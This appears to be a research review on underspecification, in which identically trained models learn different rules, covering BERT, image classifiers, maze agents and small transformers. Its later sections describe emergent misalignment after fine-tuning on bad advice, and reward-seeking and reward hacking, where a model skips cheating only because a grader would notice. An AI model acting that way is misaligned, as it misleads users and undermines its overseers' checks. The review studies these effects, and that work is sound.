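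Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the two groups differ. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and tested the result on ordinary MNLI pairs. When the models came from different groups, accuracy hardly changed unless more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model, and then it fell significantly. Accuracy barely fell for models from the same group, wherever they were joined. The groups therefore seem to differ mainly in their last layers. This difference can be detected with ordinary data, but sentences like those in HANS are still needed to find out which group relies on word overlap.

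### Underspecification and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues treat the BERT results as one case of a general problem. A training pipeline takes data from a distribution P and returns a function f. The risk of f is its expected loss on new data from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Let F* be the set of functions that the pipeline could return and whose risk is close to the lowest possible. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many functions. These functions may behave differently on data that don't come from P.

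The problem also occurs in models simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.25 per day, but the model predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 36% in the second. In their simulation, the starting value of D determined which forecast the fitting procedure returned.

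To test large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same pipeline repeatedly, usually changing only the seed, and checked that ordinary test scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some compare accuracy between subgroups, some use data that differ from the training data in a particular way, and others change single inputs to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. They checked whether scores varied more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, whether ordinary scores predicted stress-test scores, and whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

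They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on about 300 million images. ImageNet-C contains artificially damaged ImageNet pictures, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
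|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For some kinds of damage, the spread was more than ten times that on ordinary images. On ObjectNet it was only a few times as large but, unlike the spread on ordinary ImageNet, it was more than randomly scattered errors would produce. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same categories. Pairs of BiT networks, which were larger and pretrained on more data, disagreed less, on 25% and 9% respectively.

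The first medical case was a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models' results varied more on these images than on the standard test. Some of the extra variation was likely due to chance, because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. The difference in variation was still significant in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed for the new one.

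In the second case, networks used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained three types of recurrent network with five seeds each. They then shifted the recorded times of day in the test data and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should have little effect on a model that relies on the patient's physiology rather than the hospital's routine. Scores fell and became more varied. Two networks that differed only in their seed both changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. The test is imperfect because kidney function also varies over the day and the removed blood tests contain some medical information.

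A third medical result was weaker. Across ten networks that identify skin conditions, accuracy seemed to vary more than chance would explain for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03).

### Failures that all runs share

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem in which a change in the data harms every training run alike. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the familiar problem with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the image. The most accurate model for such data has to use the marks, so every good run will fail when they are missing.

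An underspecified pipeline can produce models with very different error on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple type of very wide network. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift in the inputs can triple one network's error and barely change the other's.

Both kinds of failure can occur in the same models. The 100 BERT models all failed on passives, while their results on swapped sentences depended on the seed. In the ImageNet experiments, most of the loss in accuracy was common to all runs. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points, so choosing a better seed would recover only a small part of the loss.

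The two problems also have different remedies. If the best model for the training data has to use a misleading feature, avoiding that feature lowers accuracy on such data. If the pipeline is merely underspecified, an extra requirement can rule out the bad models without lowering accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found some evidence of this. A kidney model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. In another experiment, they trained 100 BERT models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracies were all between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on the share of women in an occupation, and this reliance was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

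### When accuracy on new data follows accuracy on old data

People often object that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also do better on unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues found that the two accuracies, after a standard rescaling, had an almost linear relationship across many image classifiers. If this held everywhere, accuracy on familiar data would be a good guide to performance on unfamiliar data.

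But such a relationship across models with very different accuracies is weak evidence about models with the same accuracy. It could hold perfectly on average even if the seeds of each architecture were widely scattered around the line. Among the ResNet-50 networks, ordinary accuracy didn't reliably predict accuracy on damaged images, partly because their ordinary accuracies were so close that the differences were mostly noise. For BiT, accuracy on ordinary images had a moderate rank correlation of 0.47 with accuracy on ObjectNet.

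Higher accuracy on familiar data can also go with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals in which models must recognise tumours. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, with ten seeds and between one and ten epochs. The ten networks had similar accuracy on familiar hospitals but different accuracy at a new one. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, those that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one.

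Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relationships between test accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar data because they compared too narrow a range of models. The inverse relationship disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together but included only the versions trained for ten epochs. They found inverse relationships to varying degrees in four of five other datasets.

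Average accuracy can also hide failures on unfamiliar data. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched unfamiliar test data for subsets where this relationship breaks down. An MIT LIDS article about the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high. A search for exceptions will find some by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the images in these subsets had recognisable features in common.

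In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the usual relationship to the choice of test data. Many popular benchmarks don't include the kind of change that makes a shortcut harmful, so models that use shortcuts still do well on them. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data, supports this indirectly. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups had strong misleading correlations. On subgroups without such correlations, the predicted and actual rankings of models agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

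Ordinary test accuracy is a reasonable guide to performance on new data when those data don't reverse a shortcut that worked in training, but a developer often can't know in advance whether they will.

### Training for diversity, then choosing

Changing the seed may not reveal every solution that fits the data. For example, in the model g = a·x1 + b·x2, runs that start near zero all end near (a, b) = (½, ½), although (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data equally well.

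Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore train several models together and force them to differ. For each training example, they compute the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input, which shows which parts of the input the model is sensitive to. For every pair of models i and j, they add a penalty to the loss:

cos²(∇f_i(x), ∇f_j(x)).

The penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. In the small example, the gradient of g is (a, b), so the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets no penalty, while two copies of (½, ½) get the maximum penalty.

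This penalty alone works poorly on images because models can satisfy it by responding to different single pixels, from which we learn little about natural images. A second penalty therefore keeps each gradient close to directions in which natural images vary.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages made of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four tiles indicated the correct label, but in each of four tests only one tile did. Models trained the ordinary way used only the digit. Their accuracy was 99.8% when the digit indicated the label and about 50% when the house number or vehicle did. The new method trained eight models, then refined and combined the best of them. Picking the best model for each test gave an average accuracy of 85.4%, almost the same as training on data like the test data.

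The method doesn't show which model to use. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy at the test hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%, but that gain assumes the developer can always pick the best model. Accuracy on familiar hospitals didn't help with the choice, and the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. Averaging the models' predictions isn't a safe substitute for choosing one, and it failed completely on the collages.

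Choosing between the solutions requires extra information, such as an expert's judgement about which features should matter or labelled examples from the place where the model will be used. A few labelled examples may be enough. In the small example, the correct answer for x1 = 1, x2 = −1 distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1). On Camelyon17, accuracy on 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on the whole set. Better results are also possible without this method, since NoisyStudent, an existing technique, reached 86.7%.

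### How old the evidence is

Most of the direct evidence on how random seeds affect results on unfamiliar data comes from BERT and image classifiers studied between 2019 and 2022. These models are far smaller than current language models and had much shorter pretraining. The RoBERTa result suggests that longer pretraining might reduce the differences between seeds, but it covers only one task, and RoBERTa is also an old model.

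*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive. It uses three seeds, compared with McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs. If a strategy appears in only 12% of runs, as in the small BERT cluster, the chance that three runs all miss it is 0.88³, or about 68%.

In a more recent parallel, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned several language models with five seeds each and measured how harmful their responses were. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about one billion weights scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another, after training on the same data. These scores don't show whether the models were equally good at ordinary tasks, so this isn't a replication of the BERT study. Fine-tuning made the models substantially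 more harmful in every case, so here too part of the damage was common to all seeds.

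## Tasks built so that two rules fit the training data

The BERT experiments showed that runs with equal scores can rely on a shortcut to different degrees. But ordinary sentences contain so many clues that nobody can list all the strategies that would fit them. Researchers can instead build a task in which two known rules give the same answer on every training example, so a network can get a perfect score with either rule. They then test the network on examples where the rules disagree. The model g = a·x1 + b·x2 is a small example of this design, with "return x1" and "return x2" as the two rules.

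### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

- The equal-count rule accepts a string if o(n) = c(n), whatever the order.
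- The nested rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j, so that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | training |
| `())))(` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | final test only |

The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols, half of the first kind and half of the second. The final test had 1,000 strings of the third kind. Li and colleagues scored it by the nested rule, so a network that follows this rule gets 100% and one that only counts gets 0%.

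The researchers trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. They trained each of these 18 combinations from five sets of starting weights, using three data orders for each set. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kinds seen in training.

### Two expected clusters and a third

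Scores on the unfamiliar strings ranged from 0% to 100%. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, as the equal-count rule does. Another 28 scored at least 90%, but only three rejected every string.

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing, because networks with similar outputs form clusters around the two rules. However, roughly 130 of the 180 networks with two or three layers scored between 10% and 90%. Some of them may have needed more training. Only 53% of all the networks settled near one of the two rules before training ended, and those that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings.

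An unplanned third cluster of 18 networks accepted unfamiliar strings that started with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing parenthesis. On familiar strings, this rule alone would wrongly accept half of the bad ones, so the networks must have also used something else there.

A simple formula shows how both can be true. Suppose a network accepts a string when

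s − 10·|o(n) − c(n)|

is positive, where s is 1 if the string starts with an opening parenthesis and −1 if it doesn't. Every good training string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal counts, so it gets a value of 1. In every bad training string the counts differ by at least 2, so the value is −19 or lower. In the unfamiliar strings the counts are equal, so the second term vanishes and the first symbol decides. The training data therefore fit at least three rules, although the designers had only two in mind.

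Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, when it was useful, and that counting later overrides it on familiar strings. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting did score about 55% at an earlier stage. All the networks in the third cluster were also trained without weight decay, which normally shrinks weights that are no longer useful. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't identify the weights responsible.

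### The effects of depth, weight decay and seed

No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. All 60 trained with weight decay learned the counting rule, and 18 of the 30 trained without it used the first symbol. Two-layer networks tended to learn the nesting rule, and only 2% scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied most, with 20 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%.

Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting, so it's hard to argue that weight decay favours one rule because that rule is simpler in general. The number of attention heads made no significant difference, but the type of network did. All the LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, scored above 60%.

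Changing only the random starting weights or only the random data order also moved the score, often by 10 points or more and in the most extreme case by over 90. The two changes had similar effects.

### Predicting the rule from familiar data

If these differences leave traces inside a network, researchers might be able to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar strings without testing it on any. Li and colleagues looked at how much attention each head gives each symbol at the end of the string, when the network produces its answer. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In `())(()`, the only violation is the third symbol.

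Some heads gave all the violations clearly more attention than the other positions, or clearly less. Li and colleagues flagged a network if at least one of its heads did this on 80% or more of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the two-layer and three-layer networks, 96% of those flagged scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings. They had flagged 68% of the networks that scored above 50%.

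Most two-layer networks lean towards nesting anyway, which makes the first figure less impressive. A better test is how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network from the nested cluster above a randomly chosen one from outside it, which guessing would do half the time. The table gives the results for networks that weren't used to fit the predictors.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
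|---|---|---|
| Head that separates violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictors had been trained on other networks with the same settings, the settings alone predicted the rule better than attention did. Attention was more useful for a new combination of depth and weight decay, where the settings barely helped.

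An attention pattern can predict which rule a network follows without helping the network apply it. Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly and tested the networks again. Nested scores fell in networks whose heads had attended to the violations in unfamiliar strings, but rose in networks whose heads had attended to the other positions. In the second group, the pattern predicted nesting but worked against it. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so the same experiment on familiar data would have shown almost no effect.

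They repeated the analysis with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so moving either one to the front gives the same question. The rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Attention heads that focused on the main verb in familiar sentences predicted use of the correct rule moderately well, with a ranking score of 0.76. However, disabling this attention pattern changed the networks' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

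### Choosing the rule by changing the data

In the same grammar task, the rest of the training data can influence which rule the network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained networks with 50 random seeds on each of several data sets. The questions always fitted both rules, but most of the data sets also contained statements that the network only had to copy. In some of these statements, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing". Such statements make it useful to keep track of sentence structure, even though they don't show how to form a question.

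Without such statements, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule. When all the copied statements were of this kind, most runs learned it. With some mixtures of the two kinds of statement, different seeds led to different rules, and more runs kept switching between rules throughout training, even though their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. The rule we observe in these runs depends partly on when training stops.

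The results also depended on how varied the copied statements were. When the statements had fewer than five different sentence structures, the networks applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, the results were unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the general rule.

Wang and Murfet tried to select a rule in the parentheses task more deliberately, using the local learning coefficient. If training, like a Bayesian learner, favours solutions with a low coefficient, then data that raise the coefficient of one solution should make training less likely to end there. They used the following procedure:

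1. Take the three networks that follow the nested rule most closely and the three that follow it least, from a group of 30 that Li and colleagues had trained.
2. For 1,024 training strings, estimate how much giving each string more weight would raise the coefficient of each group.
3. Find the strings for which the two groups differ most, and describe what these strings have in common.
4. Generate thousands of similar strings, add them to the training data, remove some of the ordinary bad strings, and train new networks.

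The strings that most affected the nested networks were "almost nested", meaning correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. Those that most affected the counting networks were "almost equal", meaning that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and closing parentheses are ahead for much of the string, as in `))()`. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the new data still fit both rules.

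Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each mixture, with ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

| Training data | Strings added | Mean accuracy under the nested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 36,600 | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 76,000 | 0.497 |

After training with more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks counted. The almost-equal strings had a weaker effect in the other direction, although there were twice as many of them. Wang and Murfet suggest that this is because almost-equal strings were already more common. About 3,700 in 100,000 random strings are almost equal, compared with 500 that are almost nested.

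As planned, the first mixture raised the estimated coefficient of the nested solutions and hardly changed that of the counting solutions. The second was supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting solutions, but it lowered both coefficients, the nested one much more. The difference between them still moved in the intended direction, so more networks learned to nest, but for a reason Wang and Murfet hadn't predicted. They point out that their calculation applies to very small changes in the data, and these changes were large.

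The experiment is strong evidence that the data mix can determine which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence for the theory used to choose the mix, because there may be a simpler explanation. An almost-nested string breaks the nesting rule only at the very end, so a network that relies on detecting violations has little to detect. An almost-equal string breaks the nesting rule throughout, so violations are easy to detect. In both kinds of string the counts differ by two, as they often do in ordinary strings, so counting is neither unusually easy nor hard.

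### Colour and shape in a maze

Similar ambiguities arise in reinforcement learning, where a network called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. In 2022 Di Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went to the gem, as if they had learned the colour and not the shape.

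Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze, where training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes. They recorded which object an agent reached first and how many steps it took. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average, while randomly moving agents took 96. Agents heading for one object stepped on another by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

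When agents were given a red line and a yellow gem, most went to the gem. When the line was green instead, many went to the line and others to the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed. Both groups found their way competently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way computers store colour. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that uses only the red grid can't detect a green line and goes to the yellow gem. One that uses the green grid can detect both objects and may go to the line because of its shape.

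To test this, they trained 100 more agents on a black background and gave them a choice between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that chose the green line also tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line, as expected if they relied on the green grid. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

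The explanation is incomplete. One agent chose the green line over the red line, but also chose the red line over the yellow gem. In another experiment, the agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to make the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem, but the agents split about evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

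*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same design for other tasks. Its agents did well in mazes where the intended goal and a substitute goal coincided. The results suggest that when the goals differed, agents that failed at the intended goal could still pursue the substitute.

### How many runs it takes to find an outlier

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested them with 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

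If a share p of all runs has some unusual behaviour, the probability that k independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^k.

When p = 1/500, the chance of missing the behaviour is 0.998⁵, or 99.0%, with five runs and 0.998⁵⁰, or 90.5%, with fifty. The table compares this with more common behaviours. Its second row gives the chance of missing all nine unusual agents that the researchers list among the 512. These nine exclude another agent whose oddity the researchers consider a statistical accident.

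| Share of runs | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 1,497 |
| 9 in 512 | 91.5% | 41.2% | 169 |
| 1 in 10 | 59.0% | 0.5% | 29 |

The 1 in 500 figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single agent. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even at 1 in 90, there is a 57% chance that the behaviour would not appear in any of fifty runs. The researchers also searched through many measurements for anything unusual, which made them more likely to find something.

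The calculation assumes that we would recognise an outlier if we trained one. The agent that preferred the white gem stood out only because the researchers tested that pair of objects, so the real chance of missing such an agent is higher. But a developer who trains one model has only a 0.2% chance of getting a particular 1-in-500 behaviour. Such outliers matter more if there are many kinds of them, or if their effects are severe.

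For language models, even fifty runs of one size would be unusual. The Pythia collection that van der Wal and colleagues studied has ten runs of each size. They mention another set of ten runs, for a model with seven billion weights, but the saved models aren't public. An outlier that occurs in 1 of every 500 runs would be absent from a set of ten 98% of the time.

### From small tasks to large models

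Small constructed tasks show that networks trained on identical data with the same procedure can all reach near-perfect accuracy yet learn different rules when only the random seed differs. Researchers can also train hundreds of networks on these tasks and know exactly what each rule predicts, which is rarely possible with large models.

These tasks don't show how often this happens in large models. Their designers removed every example that would distinguish the rules, while a large collection of text probably contains many such examples. Greater variety in the data made Qin and colleagues' networks more consistent, which suggests that results may vary less between seeds when the data are richer. But rich data also contain many more patterns a model could use, and nobody has a list of them. A method like Li and colleagues' attention test requires a population of networks whose rules are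 already known.

Larger networks don't always agree more with one another. Zhao and colleagues trained networks of two sizes on the question task, using 80 seeds and data that mostly favoured the correct rule. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on the unfamiliar sentences, and few applied either rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so the extra layers made the networks more systematic without making them all learn the same rule. In the experiments with partly reset Qwen models, the larger model also split into two groups, but at a much lower share of exam questions in the training data. Greater size seems to have changed the conditions under which the split occurs without removing it. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

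*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method for choosing a rule to a larger model, a reward model with nine billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that a language model can learn to give better ones. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. Longer and more elaborately formatted answers are preferred somewhat more often, so a reward model can learn to favour style over content.

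Wang and colleagues gave each training pair a new weight, chosen to raise accuracy on test pairs where the better answer is the plainer one and lower it on pairs where the better answer is the more elaborate one. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the first group and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the second. The model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers used results on this benchmark to choose the weights, so a second benchmark is a more independent check, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. The same weights also reduced the bias in related models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not just about one model.

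This is good evidence that reweighting data can weaken a shortcut in a fairly large model, but it isn't evidence that different seeds of such a model learn different rules. Style and content didn't predict the labels equally well in the training data, and the five seeds gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the pairs where the plainer answer is better.

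## Narrow and broad solutions in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning can give a large language model the same kind of choice between rules as the constructed tasks. For example, a chat model fine-tuned only on harmful answers to medical questions can fit them by giving bad advice just about medicine or by behaving badly in general. It usually learns the general behavior, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored".

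In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used the effect to study why training tends to produce one solution rather than another. They call bad behaviour in a single field the narrow solution and bad behaviour everywhere the general solution.

### How to get the narrow solution

After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers first tried to limit the bad advice to medical questions by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Reducing that share to about a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had barely learned the narrow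 task.

They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

total loss = loss on the bad medical answers + β · KL(original model, fine-tuned model).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on examples from other fields, such as finance, and β sets its strength. With a large β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The model can therefore learn a narrow solution.

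With a smaller β, some models seemed narrow because they gave no misaligned answers at first, but they became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned a weakened form of the general solution, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

### Efficiency, stability and removing the penalty

Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow and a general version of each of three kinds of small addition to a model, keeping the model's original weights fixed, and compared the versions in two ways. One kind was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the hidden values at one layer. The other two were low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.

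Efficiency here means reaching a low loss with a small change to the model. It was measured by multiplying the learned parameters by a range of factors and recording the loss on the bad medical answers at each scale. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

They measured stability by adding noise to the learned parameters x:

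x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random and at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the total length doesn't change. At ε = 0.6, for instance, the result contains 80% of the original vector. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions. This is a measure of flatness, but because the noise is proportional to the size of the parameters, making one adapter matrix larger and the other smaller doesn't affect it.

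The most direct test was to take a narrow solution, remove the penalty and continue training. The steering vector and the adapters all returned to the general solution. Ordinary fine-tuning on these data would therefore not stop at the narrow solution, which fits the data fairly well but has a path of falling loss leading away from it.

The general solution fits medical examples better, which is surprising because both solutions can give the same bad medical advice. One conjecture is that the narrow solution must first detect that a question is medical, and that rare failures to do so add heavily to its loss. The loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Another model might give it a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.0001 in the rest. Its average probability is higher,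 at 0.86, but its loss is also higher, at 0.56. However, language models are good at detecting medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical, which weakens this explanation.

### Looking for a better-behaved solution

Soligo and colleagues had to change the loss to get a different solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the course of training would also produce one. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it partway through, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

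They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and better behaviour than the other. A large difference in behaviour within such a pair would suggest a separate minimum with less misalignment. The table shows the largest difference for each set of questions, using a score from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned). The last column shows the correlation between training loss and this score. A positive value means that runs which fitted the bad advice more closely tended to behave worse.

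| Questions | Number | Average score | Largest difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from earlier studies | 24 | 38.3 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 200 | 34.2 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Questions about harmful topics | 320 | 18.4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The 16-point difference is probably noise from using only 24 questions. Differences of 10 to 14 points also appeared when the researchers reduced the larger sets to 24 questions. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model without a higher training loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may have reached the same minimum or different minima that are all misaligned.

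The test covers one model and one set of bad advice. The schedules may not have produced much variety, since cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had almost identical training losses. Still, the result is what we would expect from the comparison by Soligo and colleagues, in which the narrow solutions had a higher loss than the general ones.

Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data also seems to lead to similar solutions. Soligo and colleagues found that the resulting models represent general misalignment by the same direction in their activations, and that they could use this direction to control the behaviour. The finding concerns activations, so it doesn't show linear mode connectivity, which is a property of the weights.

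The general solution isn't uniform, however. One model fine-tuned on insecure code had average harmlessness scores from 74 to nearly 100, depending on the question and the requested answer format. Not all the damage comes from learning to be harmful, either. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Fine-tuning may therefore partly erase earlier safety training, whatever the new answers contain.

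### Runs that end in different places

A looser training signal can lead to much more variety. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own scores. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what to reward. Zhong ran the training 60 times with different seeds, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the score, using the same prompts in the same order.

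The 60 models all ended up somewhat different. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen. Afterwards, different versions claimed to be anything from another company's model to the "Guardian Angel of China". Some claimed to have feelings, though many of these models answered "yes" to almost any question. Zhong describes the work as a toy project. The reward also depends on the model and changes along with it, so a small early preference can reinforce itself, and the 60 models are not solutions to one fixed task.

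These experiments suggest that having many solutions matters most when neither the data nor the training strongly favours one of them. In the medical experiments, training favoured the general solution so strongly that the researchers needed a penalty to avoid it.

### Reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a model could cheat on a programming test but doesn't, because it reasons that a grader would notice.

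When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two strategies produce the same outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model treats as true about its grader:

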